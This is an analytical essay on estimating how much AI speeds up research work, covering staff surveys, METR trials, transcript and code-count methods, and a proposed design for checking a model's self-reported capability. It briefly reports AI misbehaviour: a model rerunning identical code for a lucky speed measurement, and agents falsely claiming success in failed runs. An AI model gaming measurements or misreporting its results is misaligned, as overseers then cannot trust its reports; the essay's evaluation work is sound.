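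To get from "I am four times as productive with AI" to "AI is speeding up AI research", we have to make several assumptions:

1. Staff can estimate what they would have achieved without AI.
2. They all mean the same thing by productivity, and it is something that matters for research.
3. Their individual gains add up across the company and don't just move the delays elsewhere. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because staff now produce so much code.
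4. Faster staff lead to faster progress, even though progress also depends on computing power.

Trials and surveys mostly test the first two.

### How Anthropic uses staff reports

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's automated research tasks no longer helped because recent models had passed nearly all of the tasks' thresholds, so the company relied on less direct evidence, including two staff surveys.

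In one survey, 18 people compared the model with an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it could already replace such a person, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as they did for the previous model.

In the other survey, technical staff estimated how much the model raised their productivity compared with having no AI. The geometric mean (the average on a log scale) of their estimates was about 4×. This is apparently the March 2026 poll in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about 4× for output on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. The sample was much larger than those in the system cards for Claude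 Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which reported surveys of fewer than 20 people, according to METR.

Anthropic estimates that an uplift of 4× makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes this conversion. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, suggests

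speed of AI research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If staff did everything four times as fast with the same computing power, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. On this model, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies about 40 times.

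The exponent is a guess. Redwood considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible, which would give overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 2.1. So people who fully accepted the survey result could still disagree about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold.

Redwood Research also doubts the 4× figure itself. It defines uplift as how much faster a company's staff would have to work, at everything they do, to make up for losing AI. By that definition, its low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview is 1.55×. But respondents might have answered a different question, such as how much longer last week's tasks would have taken by hand. Redwood couldn't tell which question respondents had answered, because the card didn't include the wording.

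Anthropic set other evidence beside the surveys:

- An index of benchmark scores, on which the company's models had recently improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the recent period starts.
- Interviews with the people behind the main advances, who said that AI had given them no significant help.
- Follow-ups on early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions turned out to be real but smaller than people first thought, or different in kind.
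- Examples of poor work. In one, the model reran identical code many times to get a lucky speed measurement.
- Tests by outside groups. In one, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished research task.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judged, partly from conversations with employees, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and this judgement was the deciding factor. The judgement, the surveys and the interviews all depend on the impressions of the same workforce, so they could share errors. Anthropic also notes that it followed up only positive claims, which could reveal exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones. The index and the outside tests depend less on staff opinion, but the index can't show why progress sped up, and the outside tests didn't measure uplift.

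### METR's first randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can judge how much AI speeds up their work. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 real tasks that took two hours on average. The developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years.

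Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. For example, one developer expected a bug fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. METR disallowed AI for that task, and the developer finished in 24 minutes. When METR allowed AI, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose not to use AI.

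After the trial, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their completion times. Experts who had read a description of the trial also made forecasts.

| Source | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

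The developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80), but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without AI (1/1.19). They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The trial gives better evidence that they were too optimistic than that AI slowed them down by exactly 19%, because even the most favourable end of the interval is a slight slowdown, while they reported a 20% time saving.

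The direct measure also relied on self-report, since the developers logged their own hours. But logging the hours spent on a finished task is easier than guessing how long it would have taken under other conditions, and randomisation removed the need for that guess. Random mistakes in the logs would widen the interval without favouring either condition. If enthusiasm for AI led developers to record too little time on AI tasks, the true slowdown was larger than 19%.

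Becker and colleagues also considered 21 features of the setting or study design that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, while the role of the other ten was unclear. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and their projects were large and had strict quality standards. The researchers warn that the result doesn't show that AI slows down developers in other settings or that later models would do the same.

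### Why the second trial was inconclusive

METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in completion time, where a negative number means AI made the work faster.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
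|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, but METR was more concerned about which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part than before because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also led to more refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

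Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time for 50 of them and doesn't affect the other 50, so all 100 take 150 hours with AI and 200 without, a change in time of −25%. If the developer withholds 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining 70 take 120 hours with AI and 140 without, and the trial will measure −14%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks but understates the speed-up across all of the developer's work. Losing the developers who benefit most from AI has a similar effect, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

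This reasoning holds only if developers can tell, at least partly, which tasks AI helps with more. If AI did not actually help more on the tasks they withheld, leaving those tasks out would not bias the estimate. Developers in the first trial were too optimistic on average, but they might still be good at telling which tasks AI helps with most. That trial collected a forecast for every task, and METR has published the data, so researchers can check whether AI saved the most time on the tasks where developers forecast the largest savings.

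Some developers also did not finish tasks on which METR had disallowed AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, which would again make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Recording the whole period would overstate the time the task took with AI, while forgetting the minutes spent supervising the agent would understate it. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for these developers. Code quality, documentation and testing also reportedly differed between the two conditions, so tasks that took the same time didn't always involve the same amount of work.

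METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. Its belief rests partly on conversations with participants, so METR used self-reports to help interpret a trial that might otherwise have tested whether such reports were accurate.

### Speed and value

Both trials measured time, but a company trying to find out whether AI speeds up research needs to know how much more its staff achieve. The difference matters because people do different work once some tasks become easier.

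Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she spends 35 hours on her usual analyses and does them 1.4 times as fast, so she completes work that would have taken 49 hours without AI. She spends the other five hours building an interactive dashboard that would have taken 75 hours without AI but is only as valuable as seven hours of her old work.

| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
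| How much faster is she at her usual work? | 49 / 35 | 1.4× |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken by hand? | (49 + 75) / 40 | 3.1× |
| How much more value did she produce? | (49 + 7) / 40 | 1.4× |

She could honestly say that AI makes her 3.1 times as fast, although it has raised the value of her work by only 40%. She would not have built the dashboard without AI.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3×. The median uplift in value ranged from 1.4× to 2× across three questions: how long it would take without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of the respondent without AI would be needed to replace them, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI.

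Asking about value in several ways lets METR check whether people's answers are consistent. Someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say that about half the value would remain without AI. Individual answers were moderately correlated, but the typical answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR scored responses for contradictions and other signs of poor data, and removed only 10 of 359 on that basis.

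These checks can't show whether the answers are true. If AI makes no difference to someone's work but they believe it doubles the value, they can answer "two months", "two copies" and "half", and pass every check. Respondents may also have noticed that the questions overlapped and adjusted their answers to match.

The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This suggests that people value the tools, but METR considers it weak evidence about uplift because employers receive much of the benefit. METR also looked into seven people who had reported an uplift of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work to inspect, and METR is confident that both overstated the change in value. METR doubted two others because their accounts of what AI agents had done seemed implausible. One person did seem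 to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though this probably increased quantity more than value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. Because METR checked only very high answers, it could not have found people who underestimated their uplift.

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but settling the question would require a direct test on the same people.

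The sample adds to the uncertainty because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. The median respondent estimated that AI had already increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during the first trial. The two studies covered different people and different quantities, so this estimate doesn't contradict the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured.

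### Estimating uplift from transcripts

Records of people's sessions with AI show what they worked on, so researchers do not have to rely on what people remember. In a February 2026 study, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. Like Tamkin and McCrory, METR divided the estimated time without AI by the estimated time with AI, and called the result the time savings factor.

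GPT-5 read shortened transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts of the work. METR estimated the time each person had spent by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person sent at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents during it.

The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran the most main agents at once, at least 2.3 on average, but the extra work the agents did in parallel may have been less valuable. Both parts of the ratio contain error. Someone who sends one message and then reviews code for 40 minutes may be counted as working for only ten, which inflates the factor, but a single quick message also counts as ten minutes, which lowers it.

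METR compared the AI judge's estimates of how long work would have taken without AI with 34 human estimates. The judge was usually within a factor of two to three of the human estimate, and the log-scale correlation was 0.83. Tamkin and McCrory found a much lower correlation of 0.46 for Claude, but they compared its estimates with tracked time. METR used human estimates as its reference, and 26 of the 34 came from staff judging their own sessions. Human and AI estimates could agree because both rely on the same misleading clue, such as the amount of code. The judge also gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases, which the correlation doesn't measure.

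Several staff members then estimated, at the end of a working day or the start of the next, how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All their estimates were below the figure from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% interval. This may be partly because the judge's baseline was a general software engineer, while the staff compared against themselves, and people are often unusually quick at their own specialities.

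This comparison doesn't prove that the staff were right, because neither number comes from observing the work without AI. But METR has other reasons to treat the transcript figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. For one person, about 47% of the estimated hours in the eight tasks checked were for work they wouldn't have done without AI. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't speed up, the factor for the whole day is (16 + 4) / 8, or 2.5.

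Epoch AI used a similar method to study contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository. Three AI judges estimated the hours of unassisted work in each code change, and Epoch added up the median estimates for each person and day. The share of days with totals above 24 hours rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later, though the 2% represents only about two of 101 days.

The judges ranked the changes in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no true times for comparison. If the median estimates were twice as long as they should be, a "24-hour" day would contain 12 hours of work. A constant error like this would affect the level more than the trend. The trend would be misleading if AI made code longer but no more useful over the period, and the judges mistook the extra length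 for extra work. Epoch treats its results as an upper bound on time saved and acknowledges that they don't show AI caused the increase.

### Merged code as a measure of uplift

Counting output doesn't require a person or an AI to guess how long work would have taken. But AI can change the count without changing how much people achieve. Becker and colleagues point out that developers may write longer code that does the same thing or split one task into several pull requests (proposed code changes), so they defined the tasks before randomising them.

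Anthropic (2025) compared its staff's estimates of their own productivity with counts of merged pull requests. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers estimated that Claude made them 50% more productive on average. Anthropic says this roughly matches a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when its engineers adopted Claude Code. However, the same staff recalled a 20% gain from Claude a year earlier. If they were already getting that gain when the pull-request baseline was measured, the self-reported increase to compare with the 67% rise is only 25% (1.5 / 1.2). The answers were also not anonymous, and Anthropic warns that staff may have exaggerated the benefits.

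By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what it implies about the value of researchers' work. He starts with a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on the quantities of code and of everything else they produce:

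output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and the amount of code rises by a factor of 8 while other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. This hardly changed the result.

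| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold increase in code would then require AI to have sped up coding enormously, which would also have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same increase. The overall gain in productivity is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

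The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked thought were reasonable. With the first formula, a β of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9× and a β of 0.7 would give 4.3×. So an estimate based on counting code still depends on people's impressions of how researchers spend their time.

The estimate also depends on what counts as equivalent code. When Kwa allowed AI to speed up routine code more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.33× and 2.66×. He then looked at the first METR trial, where ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and the range for uplift becomes 1.84× to 2.08×. Researchers may also write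 code that they barely need because AI makes it easy or fun. The models leave out this effect because they are based on the assumption that people divide their time in the best way for research.

On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made other work 1.3 times as productive, his first estimate would rise from 2.83× to 3.22×. His overall guess is about 2.5×. He presents the assumptions and conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no human reviewer did.

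### Which comparisons are like for like

We can learn about people's judgement from a gap between their self-reports and another measure only if both cover the same people and the same quantity. Few of these comparisons meet both conditions.

| Comparison with self-report | Same people? | Same quantity? | Self-report was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured task time, Becker and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Higher |
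| METR's survey against its second trial | Mostly not | No, value and general speed against time on submitted tasks | Higher |
| Transcript estimates for METR staff | Yes | Nearly, but for a different imagined worker | Lower |
| Pull requests at Anthropic, 2025 | Partly | No | Lower |
| Merged code at Anthropic, 2026 | Partly | No | Lower |

Self-reports were too high in the only comparison with a direct measure of the same quantity for the same people. They were lower than the transcript estimates and the output counts, but those probably overstate uplift. METR knows of no study besides the first trial that compares a survey with a field experiment on the same people and metric. Epoch's analysis doesn't test self-reports because the Codex contributors weren't asked about their own uplift.

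The first trial's factor of 1.5 may not be the right correction for other surveys. Dividing Anthropic's 4× by it would give about 2.7×, close to Kwa's estimate. But the trial involved only 16 developers, more than half of them new to Cursor, and they used models from early 2025. Anthropic's respondents had more experience with AI, used a far stronger model, and were asked about output instead of time. Their error could be larger or smaller than 1.5, and no published experiment has measured it.

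## A design for checking a capability estimate based on self-report

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can complete 55% of a large collection of coding tasks, and the only evidence is the model's own yes-or-no answer about whether it can complete each task. This section proposes a study to check such a claim. The study combines existing methods in nine steps, each of which guards against a different error.

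| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the target quantity | The claim and the test measure different things |
| 2. Sample tasks at random from an easier and a harder set | The tasks are unrepresentative, or error rates depend on difficulty |
| 3. Record self-reports before any test | The model fits its answer to the result |
| 4. Score attempts without seeing the self-reports | Scorers lean towards the model's claim |
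| 5. Repeat both measures | Random error looks like disagreement |
| 6. Add a third measure with different likely faults | The first two measures share an error |
| 7. Add a predictor that never consults the model | General knowledge of difficulty looks like self-knowledge |
| 8. Include cases with known answers | A measure that can't tell success from failure looks informative |
| 9. Write down in advance what each result would mean | Researchers choose an interpretation after seeing the data |

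### Choosing the target and the tasks

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference, because treating it as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what capability is. They also show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. The study therefore needs a written definition of the capability being estimated, which here is the share of tasks in the collection that the model would complete, within the rules, in more than half of many attempts with a named harness and a fixed token limit. The question to the model should use the same definition.

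We then draw 200 tasks at random from those that take a person less than an hour and 200 from the longer ones, and weight the results to match the whole collection. Having two sets with different true shares of tasks the model can do also lets us use Hui and Walter's method.

Tasks from the same software project tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally capable systems on 400 tasks from 40 projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Analyzing each project as a single unit reduced this to 3.5%.

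### Asking, testing and scoring

We ask the model the question about each task in a new conversation, several times and in different wordings, and it answers without attempting the task. After storing all the answers, we have the model attempt each task five times.

Repeated attempts still leave some doubt. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then solved seven of those 83 at least once in eight further runs per task, which the paper attributes to chance rather than the modifications. Such rare successes don't matter for our target, but borderline tasks are easy to misclassify. Five attempts will correctly classify a task with a true success rate of 80% about 94% of the time, but this drops to 68% of the time if the true rate is 60%. We should therefore check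 whether the conclusion changes when we leave out tasks with two or three successes.

Whoever scores the attempts should see neither the self-reports nor the model's closing summary. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that customer-service agents claimed success in their last message in almost half of the failed airline and retail runs. AI judges rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. Hiding the last message didn't make the judges reliable, since none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 under any prompt. Scoring the final state of the software or database is safer where possible.

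Human scorers also need blinding, especially when they use judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of medical research, reports that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its effect on subjective yes/no outcomes, with odds ratios 36% more favourable on average. The exaggeration was negligible in analyses that combined objective and subjective outcomes. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also found exaggeration, with low certainty overall and moderate certainty for comparisons within the same trial.

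### Checks that don't depend on the model's word

For the third measure, engineers run and inspect the model's work on a random sample of tasks, including some on which the self-report and the automatic test agree. If the engineers only check the work against the written instructions, they may miss a requirement that the instructions leave out, as the automatic test did, so some of them should be people who worked on the original projects.

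The baseline, a predictor that doesn't use the model's self-report, could be other models' average success rate on each task. If it predicts the model's results as well as the self-report does, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's study, there is little reason to ask the model for a self-report.

Researchers can check whether a model correctly judges what it can do by giving it tasks they have made impossible, so that the right answer is known. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three models complete tasks that required software tools, and noted which tools every successful run used. Removing those tools produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it. GPT-5.5 did best but wrongly went ahead with an average of 23.5% of the tasks, while the worst model went ahead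 with 73.9%.

These answers weren't entirely certain either, because a human check of 283 tasks confirmed only about 94% as impossible. If GPT-5.5 correctly went ahead with all of the other 6%, its true error rate would be about 19%. A perfect result on impossible tasks also wouldn't establish the specificity on ordinary ones.

We should also test the grader on known cases. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs of a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into each. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, and an AI judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of them. These rates don't show that the judge detected the faults, because its input was identical for the fault-free runs and it flagged those just as often. We should therefore run the grader on each case with and without the fault and compare how often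 it flags them.

Using tasks that every model has failed as the known failures would be risky. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line benchmark tasks that no agent had solved. After checks, only 78 remained candidates for genuine difficulty, and the others needed repair, exclusion or more evidence.

### Fixing the interpretation in advance

Before the first run, we publish the analysis plan and a table like this one.

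| Result | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|
| The self-report and test give similar shares, and the engineers support both | The self-report is accurate on average for this model and collection |
| The self-report is higher, and the engineers confirm the failures | The model overestimates itself |
| The self-report is higher, and the engineers accept many failed attempts | The grader is too strict, so correct the test result |
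| Other models' results predict success as well as the self-report | The self-report adds little to what we know about difficulty |
| The model says yes to many of the impossible tasks | A yes is weak evidence, even if the average is right |
| Error rates differ between the easy and hard sets | One correction won't work for both sets |

The plan has to replace words like "similar" and "many" with numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state what evidence could have changed their conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for evaluators to fix their sampling strategy and decision criteria before any deployment decision.

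The plan should also disclose the pilot work. Researchers can easily try fifteen ways of asking a model about its ability, and the wording that happens to give the best match will look more accurate than it is. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes questions about how many prompts the researchers tried, which version of an AI evaluator they will use, and how they will treat refusals.

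Stopping early can also mislead. Ameur and colleagues simulated researchers who recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 tasks. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of simulations. Researchers should choose the number of tasks in advance or use intervals designed for repeated checking, which tend to be wider.

### Correcting the reported share

Suppose the study finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 for the self-report, and the model then answers yes on 55% of 400 new tasks. As before, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected share of (0.55 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 30%. The reported share has a sampling margin of about ±5 points, which the correction doubles to about ±10.

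That margin treats the two error rates as exact. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes their uncertainty:

variance = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

R is the share of n new tasks that the model reports it can do, and T is the corrected share. Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ tasks the model can do and m₀ tasks it can't, and J is Se + Sp − 1. If both error rates are estimated from 100 hand-checked tasks, the margin of error grows from ±10 to ±17 points. Asking the model about an unlimited number of new tasks would reduce it only to ±14.

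The correction can produce impossible values when it relies on very few checks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated an AI judge's specificity on one dataset from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected shares came out below zero.

Checking the new tasks directly may be a better use of the same effort. If engineers checked a random 200 of the new tasks by hand, and the true share were 30%, the margin would be about ±6 points. Using 200 hand checks to estimate the error rates gave us a margin of ±17 points.

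Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, made this comparison for AI judges. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs would have needed fewer human labels for estimating the judge's error rates than for checking random answers directly. The best pair would have saved about 31% of the labels. No pair would have saved labels on a second benchmark that included images. These figures leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to label.

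The correction therefore makes most sense when the error rates already exist and we can use them again for new tasks or models.

### When old error rates no longer apply

Suppose the model's specificity on the new tasks is really 0.50. The corrected share is then 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%, not 30%. Ameur and colleagues derive a general formula for this error:

bias = [T × (new Se − old Se) + (1 − T) × (old Sp − new Sp)] / old J

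T is now the true share. In our example, the bias is 0.875 × 0.10 / 0.50, or 17.5 points. A 10-point change in specificity causes this larger error because most of the tasks are out of reach and the old J is small. Collecting more self-reports would make the estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

The correction can become unreliable if the error rates change, which can happen because the new tasks differ in length or subject, or because the model is new. A change only in the share of tasks the model can do isn't a problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points when only the success rate changed.

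Ameur and colleagues studied this problem for an AI judge that grades several agents. They simulated four agents and gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates on an earlier set of records. The corrected estimates were still off by up to 24.5 points. Their 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time, and they never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 simulations. The judge applied the same standards to every agent, but its accuracy depended on features of the record that differed between agents. The paper cites a possible real example from an analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84 to 88% of successes in the shortest third of records but only 18 to 48% in the longest third.

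Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem with real answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions. The judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Using the same correction for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval included only values that had Gemma behind.

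On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were nearly tied. Our design could miss a harmful difference in the same way. If the model cannot do 40 of the easy tasks and 140 of the hard ones, the difference in specificity between the sets has a margin of about ±17 points, and a 10-point change is enough to turn 12.5% into 30%.

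Self-reports are probably even less likely than an AI judge's ratings to keep the same error rates when the agent changes, because the judge can stay the same but the self-reports come from the new agent.

#### A random audit of the new tasks

Ameur and colleagues recommend hand-checking a random sample of the new cases. Applied to self-reports, their method works like this:

1. Give every new task a known chance of a hand check, such as 12%.
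2. Predict each task's outcome from the self-report and from features such as length, without using that task's own hand check.
3. For each checked task, add (checked result − prediction) / 0.12 to the prediction.
4. Average the results over all the tasks.

If the prediction for a task is 0.6, its chance of being checked is 0.12, and the engineers find that the model can't do it, the task contributes 0.6 − 0.6/0.12, or −4.4. This is an odd value for one task, but each task checked at that rate represents about eight, so on average the adjustments cancel the errors in the predictions. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Engineers can check uncertain cases more often, provided that every task has some chance of being checked and the analysis uses the correct probabilities.

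In the simulation with four agents, random audits reduced the largest bias from 24.5 points to less than 0.3. In another simulation, with 48 kinds of record, auditing 12% of the new cases left an average error of about 2 points. Correcting each kind separately with 4,800 older labels left an error of 7.7 points.

These results come from partly artificial data, and Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method on real agents with live judges. The method also treats expert labels as the truth, so an error that the experts repeat will remain in the estimate. The guarantee for repeated checking holds only if the agent stays unchanged throughout the audit. The study did not cover self-reports, but the argument for random auditing applies to them too, because it doesn't depend on how the predictions are made.

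### What a small number of models can show

So far the study covers one model, and adding tasks makes its result more precise. A claim about models in general, such as that models which rate themselves highly also perform well, requires testing many models. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of studies with 25 models will find a correlation between about −0.40 and 0.40. The range is ±0.63 with 10 models and ±0.20 with 100.

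If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of 25 models will typically find a value between 0.13 and 0.75. If there is no true correlation, the largest value we would expect from chance is about 0.40, which is what Contreras found for verbosity with 25 models. Testing each model on more tasks would reduce the random error in its score but wouldn't narrow these limits. Several versions of one developer's model may also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

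### Combining the measures

We can average two estimates of the same quantity, weighting each by 1 / (standard error)², if their errors are independent and we have corrected any known bias. Suppose the corrected self-report gives 30% with a standard error of 8.7 points, and the direct test, corrected with separate hand checks, gives 24% with a standard error of 4 points. The combined estimate is 25% with a standard error of 3.6 points, so adding the self-report barely improves the precision.

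If the corrected self-report had been 60%, it would have been 36 points above the direct estimate, a gap nearly four times its standard error. Random error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Combining the two estimates with the same weights would give 30%, still with a standard error of 3.6 points, and reporting only that result would hide the conflict. We should instead report both estimates and look for the cause. We also shouldn't use this formula if the same hand checks corrected both measures, because their errors would then be dependent.

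If we know only that the specificity is between 0.50 and 0.60, the corrected share is between 12.5% and 30%, before we add sampling error. We should report that range, because reporting only the midpoint would imply that we know the specificity more precisely than we do.

### From the estimate to a decision

Underestimating a dangerous capability may cost far more than overestimating it. This should affect the decision but not the estimate. Suppose a developer needs extra safeguards if its model can do more than 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and that wrongly leaving them out would be nine times as costly as adding them unnecessarily. If p is the probability that the share exceeds 40%, the safeguards are worth adding when

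p × 9 > (1 − p) × 1

or when p is above 10%. With an estimate of 30% and a standard error of 8.7 points, p is about 12% (if the errors are roughly normal and we had no strong expectations beforehand). The developer should therefore add the safeguards, even though the model is probably below the threshold. With the combined estimate of 25% and its standard error of 3.6, p is far below 1%, and the safeguards are no longer worth their cost.

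Reporting 45% in the first case to be cautious would be a mistake, because someone else may use the number for a decision with different consequences or add their own safety margin. The developer should publish the estimate, its uncertainty and the rule for acting on it separately.

### Adapting the design to staff reports of uplift

For staff reports, the target could be how much faster people complete a fixed list of tasks with AI. The two sets would be tasks where AI is expected to help a lot and tasks where it is expected to help only a little. Staff would forecast how long each task will take with and without AI, and a random draw would then decide whether they may use AI for that task. The draw should cover every task in the team's queue, because METR's participants withheld some of the tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

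Each person does many tasks with and without AI, and reviewers who don't know which tasks involved AI judge whether the work is complete. A month later, each person answers again how much AI speeds up their work. Computer activity logs could serve as the third measure, and colleagues' measured speed-up on similar tasks could serve as a predictor that requires no input from the person. We could also include a task that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for a computation that always takes an hour, so that the correct uplift is known to be 1.

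For a reported uplift of 3×, we would calculate the ratio of reported to measured uplift, since sensitivity and specificity don't apply. We would measure that ratio again when the tools change.

### The case against the design, and a smaller version

Five attempts at each of 400 tasks make 2,000 runs, about twice as many as in a METR evaluation, plus the hand checks. Anyone who can do all this no longer needs the self-report for those tasks. The full study is worth doing mainly if people will go on to use self-reports for other tasks or later models, where the error rates may no longer apply. This is a strong objection to running the study once and relying on its correction for years, but a weaker one to a small random audit of each new model.

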